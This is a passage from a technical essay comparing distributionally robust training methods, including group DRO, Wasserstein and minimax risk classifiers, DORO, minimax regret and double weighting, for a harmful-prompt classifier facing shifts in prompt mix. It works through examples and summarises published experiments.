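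Group DRO doesn't require the operator to choose a radius, but the list of groups matters just as much. If annotators had grouped the 200 coded prompts with the plain requests, the coded prompts would make up about 2% of a group of 9,200, and group DRO would give them almost as little weight as average-loss training does.

### Sets that can contain wording never seen in training

None of the sets so far can represent a new code word. Kuhn and colleagues show that the KL and χ² divergences are both infinite if the new distribution contains anything absent from the old one, so increasing the radius of a KL or χ² ball does not help. CVaR has the same limit, and so does group DRO in practice, because its algorithm draws every example from the training set. To include new code words, a set must not be limited to the training examples.

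A Wasserstein ball measures how far a distribution has moved. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average distance over which probability must travel to turn one into the other,

W(Q, P) = min E[d(x, x′)],

where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing inputs x from Q with inputs x′ from P. A radius of 0.01 would allow all 200 coded prompts to move by 0.5 each, or all 10,000 prompts to move by 0.01. For text, developers can measure the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents passages. Training then nudges each example's embedding in the direction that most increases the loss, keeps the label, and fits the classifier to the result.

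Keeping the label assumes that nearby prompts should have the same one. The result also depends on which prompts the embedding places nearby. If the financial sense of "haircut" is close to other requests about hiding losses, a modest radius would reach it, but if it is close to requests about hair, the nudges would train the classifier to give it the wrong label.

Hanselle and colleagues compared Wasserstein and KL methods on a real change in text. They trained a reward model to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, using comparisons about helpfulness, and tested it on comparisons about harmlessness. They tuned each method's settings using only the helpfulness data.

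| Training method | Error on harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|
| Average loss | 49.0% |
| KL reweighting of examples | 49.2% |
| Wasserstein | 40.1% |
| Random noise added to the embeddings | 38.8% |

Guessing would give a 50% error, so average-loss training and KL reweighting had learned almost nothing that carried over. The Wasserstein method had learned something, but random noise did slightly better, so the benefit may have come from perturbing the inputs and not from seeking the worst case. Choosing a method well also depended on having data from the target. When Hanselle and colleagues chose a single method using held-out helpfulness data, its error on harmlessness was 48.0%. When they chose using some of the harmlessness data, the error was 38.6%. An operator with no sample of future prompts would have to choose the first way. The experiment tested comparisons between pairs of replies,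 not harm classification, and no method reweighted the data towards a guessed target.

Minimax risk classifiers, which Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020) introduced in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*, drop the reference to individual examples altogether. The uncertainty set restricts only the averages of certain features:

𝒬 = { Q : |E_Q[Φᵢ(x, y)] − aᵢ| ≤ sᵢ for every feature i }.

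Each feature Φᵢ is a number computed from a prompt and its label, for instance 1 if the prompt is harmful and uses coded wording, and 0 otherwise. Its average over the training data is aᵢ. A distribution belongs to the set if its average for each feature is within a margin sᵢ of aᵢ, even if it consists entirely of unseen prompts.

The method minimises the worst error rate instead of the worst cross-entropy, and it considers every possible classification rule, including rules that flag a prompt with some probability. Von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory helps turn this into a manageable problem with one coefficient μᵢ per feature. In the form that Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022) give in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, training solves

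min_μ { 1 − Σᵢ aᵢμᵢ + φ(μ) + Σᵢ sᵢ|μᵢ| }.

Here φ(μ) is the smallest offset that stops the label probabilities from adding up to more than 1 on any prompt. The last term discourages the classifier from relying on features with wide margins.

The minimum value found in training is the worst error rate over the set 𝒬, so training produces an error bound without any test data. The bound covers every distribution in 𝒬 and rises predictably outside it. If a future average differs from aᵢ by dᵢ, the bound rises by at most Σᵢ (|dᵢ| − sᵢ) · |μᵢ|. Suppose harmful coded prompts were 1% of the training data, with a margin of half a percentage point and a coefficient of 0.8. If they grow to 6% and all other averages stay within their margins, the bound rises by at most (0.05 − 0.005) · 0.8 = 0.036, so a bound of 8% becomes at most 11.6%. An operator could calculate this in advance for any drift in the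 averages.

Sets built only from the training inputs cannot provide such a bound for a finite sample, because they leave out the distribution that the sample came from. Mazuelas and colleagues ran tests on ten tabular datasets, where the version that always gives a definite label had an error rate within one percentage point of that of a conventional classifier tuned by cross-validation. Its bounds differed from the actual error by around ten points, while the bounds for the version that assigns labels with probabilities differed by around five. None of the datasets was text, and the test data came from the same source as the training data. The margins were also set to match sampling error, so for changing prompts the operator would have to widen them by judgement and accept a looser bound.

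A set can also include unseen wording without providing enough information to label it. If a prompt's features favour neither label enough to exceed the offset, the classifier gives each label a probability of one half. Some other sets are even less informative. For example, an unrestricted total-variation ball of radius 0.05 allows 5% of future prompts to be anything, so the learner has no information about what to prepare for. Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature also restricts this ball to the training examples.

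### When the worst case is a labelling mistake

An adversary that puts more weight on high-loss examples will emphasise neglected kinds of prompts, but also mislabelled ones. Suppose annotators mislabelled 1% of the plain requests, or 90 prompts. A classifier that gives the true label a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 3.0 on each of them, far above the 0.9 on coded prompts. CVaR at α = 0.02 trains on the 200 examples with the highest losses, so these 90 would receive 45% of the weight, compared with 0.9% in average-loss training.

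In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and χ² training were less accurate than average-loss training, both overall and on the worst demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. When the researchers removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training examples, both methods became accurate and stable. Removing the hardest fifth of a dataset might help for other reasons, so their next experiment is better evidence. They randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, which barely affected average-loss training but made both worst-case methods perform much worse.

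*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) does the opposite of worst-case training. It keeps the f-divergence ball but minimises over it instead of maximising, which lowers the weight of high-loss examples on the assumption that their labels are probably wrong. A high loss on a coded prompt might mean that the classifier has not learned coded wording well or that an annotator misread the prompt, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which.

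DORO, the method of Zhai and colleagues, combines the two. In each batch, it sorts the examples by loss, discards the fraction ε with the highest losses, and applies CVaR or χ² training to the rest. The discarded examples stay in the dataset and can be used again later if their losses fall. One test used photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
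|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 95.0% | 53.9% |
| CVaR | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| CVaR with DORO | 92.9% | 72.2% |

Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings and the final model. They found that choosing well without these labels was very hard, which makes a method meant for unknown groups somewhat less appealing.

The method is also sensitive to the choice of ε. In the example with 90 mislabelled prompts, ε = 0.01 discards the 100 prompts with the highest losses, which are all 90 mistakes and ten coded prompts. Setting ε = 0.03 discards 300, including all the coded prompts in the dataset, the group the operator wanted to protect. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.005 and fell at higher values.

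The theory is weakest for rare groups. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO loss and (3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε)), where α is the smallest group's share and σ is a ceiling on the root-mean-square loss. For a group of 2% and ε = 0.01, the second quantity is about 15σ, but the ceiling on the overall loss already limits such a group's mean loss to about 7σ. The theorem therefore adds information about a 2% group only when ε is below about 0.002.

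Another response is to restrict which distributions the adversary can choose. In group DRO, the adversary can only reweight whole named groups, so it cannot single out the 90 mistakes. Parametric adversaries, which Michel has developed for text, use a neural network to choose the distribution, which makes scattered errors with nothing in common harder to target.

Neither restriction helps when no classifier can learn one of the groups. If half the coded prompts are harmful and nothing in the text distinguishes them from the rest, no classifier can get its cross-entropy on coded prompts below 0.69. Group DRO will keep raising that group's weight as long as the other groups have lower losses, and it will trade higher losses on plain requests for any small gain on coded ones. One alternative is to minimise the worst regret, where regret is the classifier's loss on a distribution minus the lowest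 loss any available classifier could reach on it.

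## Which does better when the guess is right, and when it is wrong?

Suppose an operator can choose among three trained classifiers: one specialized for plain requests, a compromise, and one whose error rate is fairly even across groups. The table gives their error rates on each group and on four possible mixes. To keep the arithmetic simple, each training method selects a classifier by error rate rather than cross-entropy, and a missed harmful prompt counts the same as a wrongly flagged benign one.

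| Prompts (A/B/C) | Specialist | Compromise | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only (A) | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| Fictional framing only (B) | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Coded wording only (C) | 40% | 30% | 14% |
| 90/8/2, no change | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.2% |
| 50/40/10, the operator's guess | 13.0% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| 60/10/30 | 15.2% | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| 40/10/50, a surge in coded wording | 22.8% | 17.4% | 12.2% |

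Average-loss training picks the specialist, which does best on the training mix. Reweighting to the guessed 50/40/10 mix picks the compromise. Group DRO compares the classifiers only by their error rates on their worst groups, which are 40%, 30% and 14%, so it picks the even classifier, which has the 14% rate.

If the guess is right, the compromise beats the even classifier by 3 points. If nothing changes, it wins by 5.4 points, even though the guess is then badly wrong. The even classifier wins by 5.2 points in the surge. Group DRO is therefore the better choice only if the guess is wrong in a particular direction, allowing too little for the group that the compromise handles worst.

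### The break-even point

Write a, b and c for next month's shares of the three groups. The even classifier has the lower error rate when

10a + 12b + 14c < 4a + 8b + 30c, or 16c > 6a + 4b.

It gains 16 points on coded prompts but loses 6 on plain ones and 4 on fictional ones. It breaks even when coded prompts make up 20% of all prompts if the rest use fictional framing, or about 27% if the rest are plain. The operator mainly has to judge whether coded prompts will grow from 2% of the total to about a quarter.

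That figure is uncertain. If the operator measured the error rates on 200 coded test prompts, the 16-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points either way at 95% confidence, treating the two measurements as independent. If fictional prompts stay at 8%, the break-even would be about 20% coded prompts for a true gap of 24 points and about 42% for a true gap of 8 points.

An operator who can assign probabilities to the possible months doesn't need worst-case training. A classifier's error rate on a mix is a weighted average of its error rates on the prompt groups, so its expected error over several possible months equals its error on the probability-weighted average of their mixes. If next month will be either the guessed mix or the surge, the even classifier has the lower expected error only when the surge has a probability above 37%. The case for group DRO is stronger when one very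 bad month would do more damage than many slightly worse ones, or when nobody can justify a probability.

### Allowing for error around a guess

The operator can also start from a guess and prepare for mixes near it. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, judge a classifier by its accuracy on the worst mix within a radius δ of a chosen target mix. At a radius of zero, this is the accuracy on the guess, and at a very large radius it is the accuracy on the worst group. For the three classifiers above, with KL divergence as the distance and 50/40/10 as the target, the best choice switches from the compromise to the even classifier at a radius of about 0.09. The compromise's worst mix at that radius is roughly 39/37/24, close to the break-even. The operator still has to decide whether a month with 24% coded prompts is worth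 preparing for, but can do so without giving up the guess.

Wei and colleagues apply this to a finished model by multiplying its probability for each class by a factor learned on held-out data, so one model can be used for several radii without retraining. With only two classes, however, these factors only move the threshold. They could not turn the compromise into the even classifier, because the even classifier ranks coded prompts differently.

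Training against a restricted set of class shares can change the model itself. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on the worst class shares within a KL ball around the old ones. Their example is a model with an average error of about 24% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, but about 80% on some classes. An unrestricted adversary could put all its weight on one such class.

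Sometimes the operator knows only one fact about next month's mix. *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, 2021) finds the distribution closest to the training distribution, measured by KL divergence, that fits what is known. If the operator knows only that coded prompts will make up at least 30%, the result is about 64/6/30, because the other two groups keep their old proportions relative to each other. The even classifier does slightly better on this mix, at 11.3% against 12.0%. The method then trains for the worst case among distributions near this mix that also satisfy the known fact. If coded prompts stay at 2%, the true mix lies outside that set. The method needs some such knowledge because, according to Sutter and colleagues, learning under an arbitrary, unknown shift is hopeless in general.

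### Why a hopeless group can mislead group DRO

We now add a fourth group of ambiguous prompts (D), on which the specialist, the compromise and the even classifier have error rates of 41%, 40% and 42%. These are now each classifier's highest error rates, so group DRO switches from the even classifier to the compromise. The switch lowers the error rate by two points on ambiguous prompts and raises it by 16 on coded ones.

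Regret avoids this trade. The table shows each classifier's regret on each group, in points above the lowest error.

| Group | Lowest error | Specialist | Compromise | Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (A) | 2% | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Fictional (B) | 8% | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Coded (C) | 14% | 26 | 16 | 0 |
| Ambiguous (D) | 40% | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Largest regret | | 26 | 16 | 8 |

Minimising the largest regret picks the even classifier again. The operator doesn't need to check mixtures of the groups separately, because the regret on a mixture is never more than the average of the regrets on the groups in it.

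Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, develop this into a training method. Where worst-case training minimises the largest loss over the uncertainty set 𝒬, theirs solves

min_θ max_{Q ∈ 𝒬} { E_Q[ℓ(θ)] − min_θ′ E_Q[ℓ(θ′)] }.

Their smallest example involves predicting a number under squared error. In one possible future the number is always 0.1. In the other it is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so even the best constant prediction has an expected loss of 0.25. The learner may predict only 0.3 or 0.6. Predicting 0.3 gives an expected loss of 0.04 in the first future and 0.29 in the second, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Worst-case training gives 0.6 because that reduces the largest loss from 0.29 to 0.26. Compared with predicting 0.3, this lowers the loss by 0.03 in the noisy future but raises it by 0.21 in the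 predictable one. Minimising the largest regret gives 0.3 instead.

The guarantees differ in the same way. In the example with four groups, group DRO guarantees an error rate of at most 40% on any mix, which is a loose bound for a month of mostly plain requests. The regret method guarantees an error rate within 8 points of the best available classifier on every mix. Agarwal and Zhang prove a version of this guarantee for classifiers learned from a sample, in which the worst regret exceeds the lowest achievable one by a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d₂/n), where d₂ is the largest mean squared weight among the possible futures. The same quantity determines the effective sample size in reweighted training, so preparing for rare prompts still loosens the guarantee when minimising regret.

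They also propose a variant that divides the regret on each future by a factor that grows with the weights it requires, which can change which classifier is chosen. For example, if next month could consist entirely of any one of the first three groups, then with 10,000 training examples the factors are about 1.1 for plain requests, 3.7 for fictional ones and 7.6 for coded ones. The even classifier's 8 points of regret on plain requests remain about 7.5 after division, while the compromise's 16 points on coded prompts shrink to 2.1, so the compromise becomes the better choice. The reason for dividing is that 200 coded examples support weaker conclusions than 9,000 plain ones. An operator who fears coded prompts because they are rare and dangerous may not want to discount the regret on them.

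Minimising regret has its own weakness, because the result depends on which other classifiers are available. Suppose the operator also tries a model that has memorised many of the ambiguous examples, with a measured error of 20% on them and 50% on everything else. Nobody would deploy it, but it lowers the benchmark on ambiguous prompts from 40% to 20%. The largest regrets become 20 points for the compromise and 22 for the even classifier, so minimising regret picks the compromise. Agarwal and Zhang give a similar case, in which one classifier has a loss of 0 in the first future and 1 in the second. Of the two serious candidates, one has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and the other has losses of slightly more than 0.5 and 0.4. Minimising regret picks the first because its loss is marginally closer to 0 in the first future. Agarwal and Zhang concede that ordinary worst-case training arguably gives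 the better result there, and suggest that overfitting could produce such cases in practice.

The benchmarks also take work to compute, because the training procedure must first find the best classifier for each possible future. It then alternates between retraining on a weighted blend of the futures and raising the weight of those with high regret. To make the optimisation error as small as the sampling error, Agarwal and Zhang suggest n² rounds for n examples. With 10,000 examples that would be 100 million training runs, too many to use the procedure as written for a neural classifier. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) addresses this problem, using "excess risk" to mean regret. Agarwal and Zhang report no experiments, so their case for regret rests on proofs and small examples.

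### A robust classifier that still needs the target

The methods so far guard against an unknown mix of prompts. Some classifiers that researchers also call robust assume that the mix is known and guard against unknown labels instead. In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, Liu and Ziebart (2014) let an adversary label the target prompts in any way that reproduces certain averages measured on the training data, such as how often harmful prompts contain a given word. The learner then minimises its worst-case cross-entropy on the target prompts.

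The solution has a simple form. With features f(x, y), parameters θ and the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the probability of each label is proportional to

exp( θ · f(x, y) / w(x) ).

The robust classifier divides the evidence by the density ratio, which weakens it on prompts that are more common in the target than in the training data. Suppose a standard logistic classifier with the same θ would give a prompt a harm score of 0.95. The robust score is 0.64 if the prompt is five times as common in the target, and 0.53 if it is 25 times as common. A kind of prompt that never occurs in the training data gets exactly 0.5. In the 25-times case, reweighted training would instead multiply the loss on the few similar training examples by 25, and the classifier might become very confident because of them.

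The operator therefore needs the density ratio for every prompt, both during training and whenever the classifier scores a prompt. An error in the guessed target makes the classifier's scores uncertain on the wrong prompts. Liu and Ziebart show that their method reduces to reweighted training under the assumption that reweighted averages from the training data hold on the target.

They compared the methods on four small tabular datasets, drawing 50 biased training samples and unbiased test samples from each. They measured cross-entropy loss in base 2, on which a classifier that always predicts a probability of 0.5 scores exactly 1. The robust classifier did better than that on all four datasets. Reweighted and average-loss training did worse than 1 on three of them, but better than the robust classifier on the fourth, which concerned nursery-school applications. This loss heavily penalises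 confident mistakes, which the robust classifier is designed to avoid, so the results are weaker evidence of how many prompts each method would label correctly.

A classifier can also be too cautious. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) shows that a classifier with too few features can match the training averages by being confident mainly where target inputs are rare, which leaves it unsure about the inputs it will receive. In the paper's two-dimensional example, adding more complex features cut the target loss from 0.74 to 0.53.

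### Weighting both the old prompts and the new ones

Reweighted training has trouble when some prompts are much more common in the target than in the training data. Liu and Ziebart's classifier becomes overconfident when some prompts are much rarer in the target, because it divides by w(x), which is very small for those prompts. The two distributions can also overlap only partly, and Fang and colleagues consider such cases more common than those the standard weighting methods handle well.

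Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, combine the two approaches. They give each training prompt a weight β and each target prompt a weight α:

β(x) = min( w(x), C ), α(x) = min( C/w(x), 1 ).

The cap C limits β, the weight on each old prompt. When the cap lowers β, it lowers α, the weight on the matching new prompt, by the same factor, so that α(x) · q(x) = β(x) · p(x) for every prompt. In the guess of 40/10/50, coded prompts need a β of 25. With a cap of 10, β is 10 and α is 0.4. Old and new coded prompts then have the same total weight, since 10 × 2% and 0.4 × 50% are both 20%. Double weighting keeps the mix that the classifier trains for, which clipping alone would change, but it makes the classifier less confident about coded prompts.

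The weights then define the uncertainty set of a minimax risk classifier. Such a set usually restricts only the averages of certain features, but here it also fixes the distribution of target prompts, so the adversary can again change only the labels. Segovia-Martín and colleagues prove an error bound that improves as if the sample had grown by the square of the factor by which the largest weight is reduced. Reducing that weight from 25 to 10 would count as having 6.25 times as many examples. The usual formula for effective sample size gives a smaller increase, from 780 to 2,130, or 2.7 times, because it depends on all the weights and not just the largest.

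In simulations with 100 training and 100 test points, reweighting did poorly when the training data failed to cover the test data, and the robust classifier did poorly in the reverse case. Double weighting worked in both cases. On 16 variants of four tabular datasets with artificial shifts, the version of double weighting that minimises the error rate was best or tied for best on 12, and never more than two points behind the best method. The differences were often small, and a reweighting method based on the bounded relative ratio nearly matched it on many variants.

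The test closest to user prompts used the 20 Newsgroups collection of online posts, with training and test posts from different periods. The task was to tell which of two broad topics a post belonged to. In each of 100 repetitions, Segovia-Martín and colleagues drew 1,000 labelled training posts and 1,000 test posts, and the methods could use the test posts without their labels. The table also includes the error from always naming the larger class and the error of their own method with every α fixed at 1, which turns off the weighting of test posts.

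| Topics | Larger class | Reweighted | Robust | Kernel mean matching | Double weighting, α = 1 | Double weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing or science | 45% | 41% | 42% | 40% | 25% | 22% |
| Computing or debate | 40% | 37% | 40% | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Recreation or science | 50% | 43% | 42% | 41% | 19% | 17% |
| Recreation or debate | 45% | 40% | 41% | 38% | 18% | 15% |
| Science or debate | 45% | 41% | 41% | 39% | 22% | 20% |

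Reweighting had errors of 37% to 43%, the robust classifier 40% to 42%, and double weighting 11% to 22%. With α fixed at 1, double weighting's procedure for choosing weights reduces to kernel mean matching, but its errors were already 17% to 25%. Adding the second set of weights lowered them by only two to six points. Most of the advantage must therefore come from something other than the second set of weights, such as the minimax risk classifier or how the researchers set its margins.

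The older methods' results are also so close to what always naming the larger class would give that they are a poor basis for choosing between reweighting and worst-case training. Segovia-Martín and colleagues list no average-loss classifier for the newsgroups, so we can't tell whether reweighting helped there. The robust method in the table is Liu and Ziebart's, which needs the target, and the comparison did not include group DRO. The experiment does use real text and a real passage of time, which most tests of these methods lack, but sorting posts by topic is a different task from judging harm.

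*A Unified View of Double-Weighting for Marginal Distribution Shift* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2025) extends the method to label shift and to training data from several sources, with separate weights for each source. This could suit an operator with labelled prompts from several services.

Without any prompts from next month, the operator can calculate α and β only from guessed shares, so any error in the guess carries over to the classifier. If the operator prepares for 50% coded prompts with a cap of 10 and the surge never comes, the classifier will still score coded prompts too low, giving 0.76 when the evidence would normally support 0.95.

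## Can the two methods end up with the same classifier?

Reweighted training and worst-case training both minimise a weighted average of losses. The operator chooses the weights in reweighted training, while in worst-case training they are calculated. The two methods can produce the same classifier if their weights match. Of the three candidates, group DRO selected the even classifier, which has error rates of 10%, 12% and 14% on plain, fictional and coded prompts. An operator who guessed that all prompts would be coded, and reweighted the training data to match, would have selected it too.

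### The least favourable distribution

The all-coded mix is the least favourable distribution in that example, meaning the one in the uncertainty set where the lowest achievable loss is highest. A least favourable distribution often contains more than one group. Suppose a classifier receives the same sentence from two services. The sentence is harmful in 10% of cases on the first and 60% on the second, but the classifier cannot tell which service it came from, so it must give one score. If a share λ of the training examples comes from the second service, average-loss training gives a score of 0.1 + 0.5λ, the harmful share in the data. The lowest achievable cross-entropy is highest when that score is 0.5, which happens at λ = 0.8. A score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on both services, and any other score has a higher loss on one of them. Group DRO therefore gives 0.5, and so does average-loss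 training on a 20/80 mix.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-case solution also minimises the average loss on some distribution in the uncertainty set if the loss is a convex function of the parameters, as in logistic regression, and the sets of distributions and parameters are convex, closed and bounded. But the weights that produce this distribution depend on the solution, so finding them is as hard as solving the worst-case problem.

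Without convexity, there may be no weights that make reweighting pick the same classifier as group DRO. Suppose three classifiers have these error rates on two groups: 5% and 50%, 50% and 5%, and 30% on both. Group DRO picks the third. Reweighting never does, because the third averages 30% under any weights, while at least one of the first two averages 27.5% or less. Choosing between the first two with equal probability for each prompt would give an expected error rate of 27.5% on both groups, which is lower than the third classifier's. Allowing such random choices makes the set of options convex.

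Part of the link between the two methods still holds for neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove that every local minimum of group DRO is a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of the average loss on some mixture of the groups. That point could be a maximum of the average loss, but they consider this unlikely in large networks, whose loss surfaces are almost flat in most directions, and show that the usual DRO algorithms would not find such a solution anyway. They see no substantial practical difference between running one of these algorithms and minimising the average loss on a well-chosen mixture.

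Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse: any local minimum of reweighted training is a local minimum of a worst-case problem in which each group has its own allowance, subtracted from its loss before taking the maximum. Reweighting to the 50/40/10 guess picked the compromise, with errors of 4%, 8% and 30%. If those three errors are the allowances, the compromise exceeds none of them, while the even classifier exceeds them by up to 6 points and the specialist by up to 12, so worst-case training picks the compromise too. Guessing what future prompts will be therefore means judging how much worse the classifier may do on some groups than on others. If each allowance is instead the lowest loss achievable on that group alone, worst-case training minimises regret. They advise measuring those lowest losses first, because worst-case training cannot produce an acceptable classifier if even the models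 trained for single groups are unacceptable.

Choosing a good mixture is difficult. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with a common fixed mixture that gives every group equal total weight. On photographs of birds and celebrities, equal weights did almost as well as group DRO. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, equal weights did worse than average-loss training, both on average and on the worst group. The networks seemed to overemphasise the rare group at the expense of the others. This does not contradict Słowik and Bottou, since equal weights need not be the least favourable ones.

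### Calculating the weights in advance

In *MixMax*, Thudi and Maddison (2024) find the mixture before training. They assume a learner that can represent any bounded function, an idealisation of a large network, and prove that group DRO then reduces to fitting the mixture with the highest Bayes error, which is the loss of the best possible classifier. With cross-entropy, this loss is a concave function of the group weights, so a simple search can find its maximum.

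The procedure begins by training a separate model f_g on each group. For group weights λ_g, the best classifier on the mixture is

f_λ(x) = Σ_g λ_g p_g(x) f_g(x) / Σ_g λ_g p_g(x),

where p_g(x) is how often group g contains the input x. The search measures the loss of this combined classifier, raises the weights that increase it, and repeats. The operator can then train a new model on the reweighted data or use the combined classifier directly.

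Thudi and Maddison compared these weights with equal group weights using XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, on census records and on lists of attributes describing celebrities' faces. These weights matched or beat equal weights on worst-group accuracy in every setting, by up to 3.2 percentage points. Gains tended to be larger where separate models for each group had a bigger advantage over the balanced model. Neither dataset was text. The method would be harder to apply to text because estimating p_g(x) for inputs with many features can take a lot of data.

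If a prompt's wording determines which of the three groups it belongs to, only one p_g(x) in the formula is above zero for each prompt, so f_λ(x) is that group's own classifier whatever the weights. A learner with unlimited capacity and data would then not need reweighting or worst-case training. The mixture with the highest Bayes error would consist entirely of the group that is hardest to classify. If the ambiguous prompts were included, they would get all the weight, and a real model would learn nothing about the other groups.

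*Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) gives a separate theoretical argument for equal weights. It considers every distribution whose entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, is at most γ below that of the uniform distribution. These distributions form a KL ball of radius γ around the uniform distribution instead of the training distribution. The paper proves that if a learner can reach the same error rate, below 50%, on whatever distribution it trains on, then training on the uniform distribution gives the best worst-case guarantee. The operator doesn't need to know γ to use this result. If a classifier has 5% error on the uniform distribution and γ = 0.1, the paper's simplified bound guarantees an error of at most 26% on any distribution in the set.

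The condition of equal achievable error fails if some prompts are harder than others. A uniform distribution over prompts is also hard to define, because most possible strings of characters are gibberish. Balancing named groups is more practical, though the theorem does not cover it. Balancing the 10,000 training prompts would require weights of 0.37, 4.2 and 16.7, which would reduce the effective sample size to about 1,400. Loukas and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem ignores sampling error and that the theorem matters less when the operator has information about the target.

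### Why reweighting individual prompts may change nothing

Worst-case training can also end up with the same classifier as average-loss training. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) studied an adversary that can reweight each example separately within an f-divergence ball around the training distribution, such as a KL or χ² ball. They proved a result for 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Of two classifiers, the one with the lower average error also has the lower worst-case error, as long as its worst-case error is below 100%.

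CVaR makes the reason easy to see. At α = 0.1, the adversary puts all its weight on the worst tenth of the data. A classifier with 4% error on 10,000 prompts makes 400 mistakes, which all fit within the worst 1,000 prompts, so its worst-case error is 400/1,000, or 40%. With 5% error, it is 50%. In general,

worst-case error = min(1, average error / α),

as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. Every mistake has the same loss, so it makes no difference whether the mistakes are spread evenly or concentrated on coded prompts. A KL ball of radius 0.6 turns errors of 4% and 5% into 39% and 42%, again in the same order.

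This result does not apply to named groups, because the adversary has to reweight a whole group at a time. To increase the weight of a mistake on a coded prompt, it must also increase the weight of every coded prompt that the classifier gets right. It therefore matters which group the mistakes are in. The table compares both kinds of adversary on the three candidate classifiers, starting from the 90/8/2 training mix.

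| Error measure | Specialist | Compromise | Even | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.2% | Specialist |
| CVaR at 0.1, individual prompts | 42% | 48% | 100% | Specialist |
| χ² ball of radius 4, individual prompts | 44% | 48% | 71% | Specialist |
| χ² ball of radius 4, whole groups | 18.3% | 12.3% | 11.8% | Even |
| All mixes of the groups | 40% | 30% | 14% | Even |

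The two χ² rows have the same radius, so only the grouping changes the choice of classifier. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping examples by when or where they were collected, because examples collected together are likely to become more or less common together. An operator could group old prompts by month, but that would prepare the classifier only for mixtures of past months.

The result means that an operator who chooses settings by worst-case error over an f-divergence ball without groups will select the same model as one who uses ordinary validation accuracy. This no longer holds in general if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a missed harmful prompt counts five times as much as a false flag. One classifier wrongly flags 4% of all prompts and misses nothing, and another never flags wrongly but misses harmful prompts that make up 0.7% of the total. The second has the lower average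 loss (0.035 against 0.040), but the first has the lower worst-case loss in the χ² ball of radius 4 (0.43 against 0.87). Operators of harm classifiers rarely count both errors equally, so the theorem fits their situation less well than it fits a standard accuracy benchmark.

Classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, for which the results are less complete. Hu and colleagues prove that if the model can represent any function and is trained on the true training distribution, at least one worst-case solution classifies prompts the same way as the best classifier for that distribution. For real models and finite data, they prove that a stationary point of worst-case training is also a stationary point of average-loss training with a steeper loss. In a KL ball, the steeper loss is proportional to exp(ℓ/τ). At τ = 0.26, the value from the earlier KL example, the loss on a prompt whose correct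 label has a probability of 0.1 is about 4,700 times the loss when that probability is 0.9. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the ratio is 22. A steeper loss can still lead to a different classifier, as CVaR training did on the celebrity photographs in the DORO experiments. It also makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, including mislabelled prompts.

Hu and colleagues also tested linear classifiers on the 20 Newsgroups posts. They merged the topics into seven classes and kept the original topics as groups. The worst-case column gives the error on the worst mix of topics within a KL ball of radius 0.5.

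| Training method | Average error | Worst-case error over topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 19.0% | 35.6% |
| KL ball, individual posts | 20.6% | 37.8% |
| KL ball, whole topics | 23.3% | 31.1% |

Reweighting individual posts gave slightly higher worst-case and average error than average-loss training. Reweighting whole topics lowered the worst-case error by 4.5 points but raised the average error by 4.3 points. The posts are real text, but the shift was calculated from the test data instead of observed over time. The experiment also did not test a classifier reweighted to a guessed target.

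Choosing a classifier at random for each input is another way around the theorem. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five models, each with 90% accuracy, whose mistakes never overlap. Each model alone has a CVaR error of 100% at α = 0.1. Picking one at random for each input keeps the average accuracy at 90% but lowers the CVaR error to 20%, because no input has more than a one-in-five chance of a mistake. A harm classifier that did this, however, could pass a prompt on one attempt and flag it on the next.

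### When long training cancels the weights

The results so far concern each method's objective, but a large network can also end up with the same classifier under both methods because of how it trains. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analyses any method that gives each training example a weight, whether the weights are fixed or change during training. This covers reweighted training, group DRO and the worst-case methods that use only the training examples.

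Their basic argument concerns a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained by gradient descent on squared error:

1. Each update adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights affect the multiples, but not the inputs.
2. The total change in the parameters is therefore always a combination of the training inputs.
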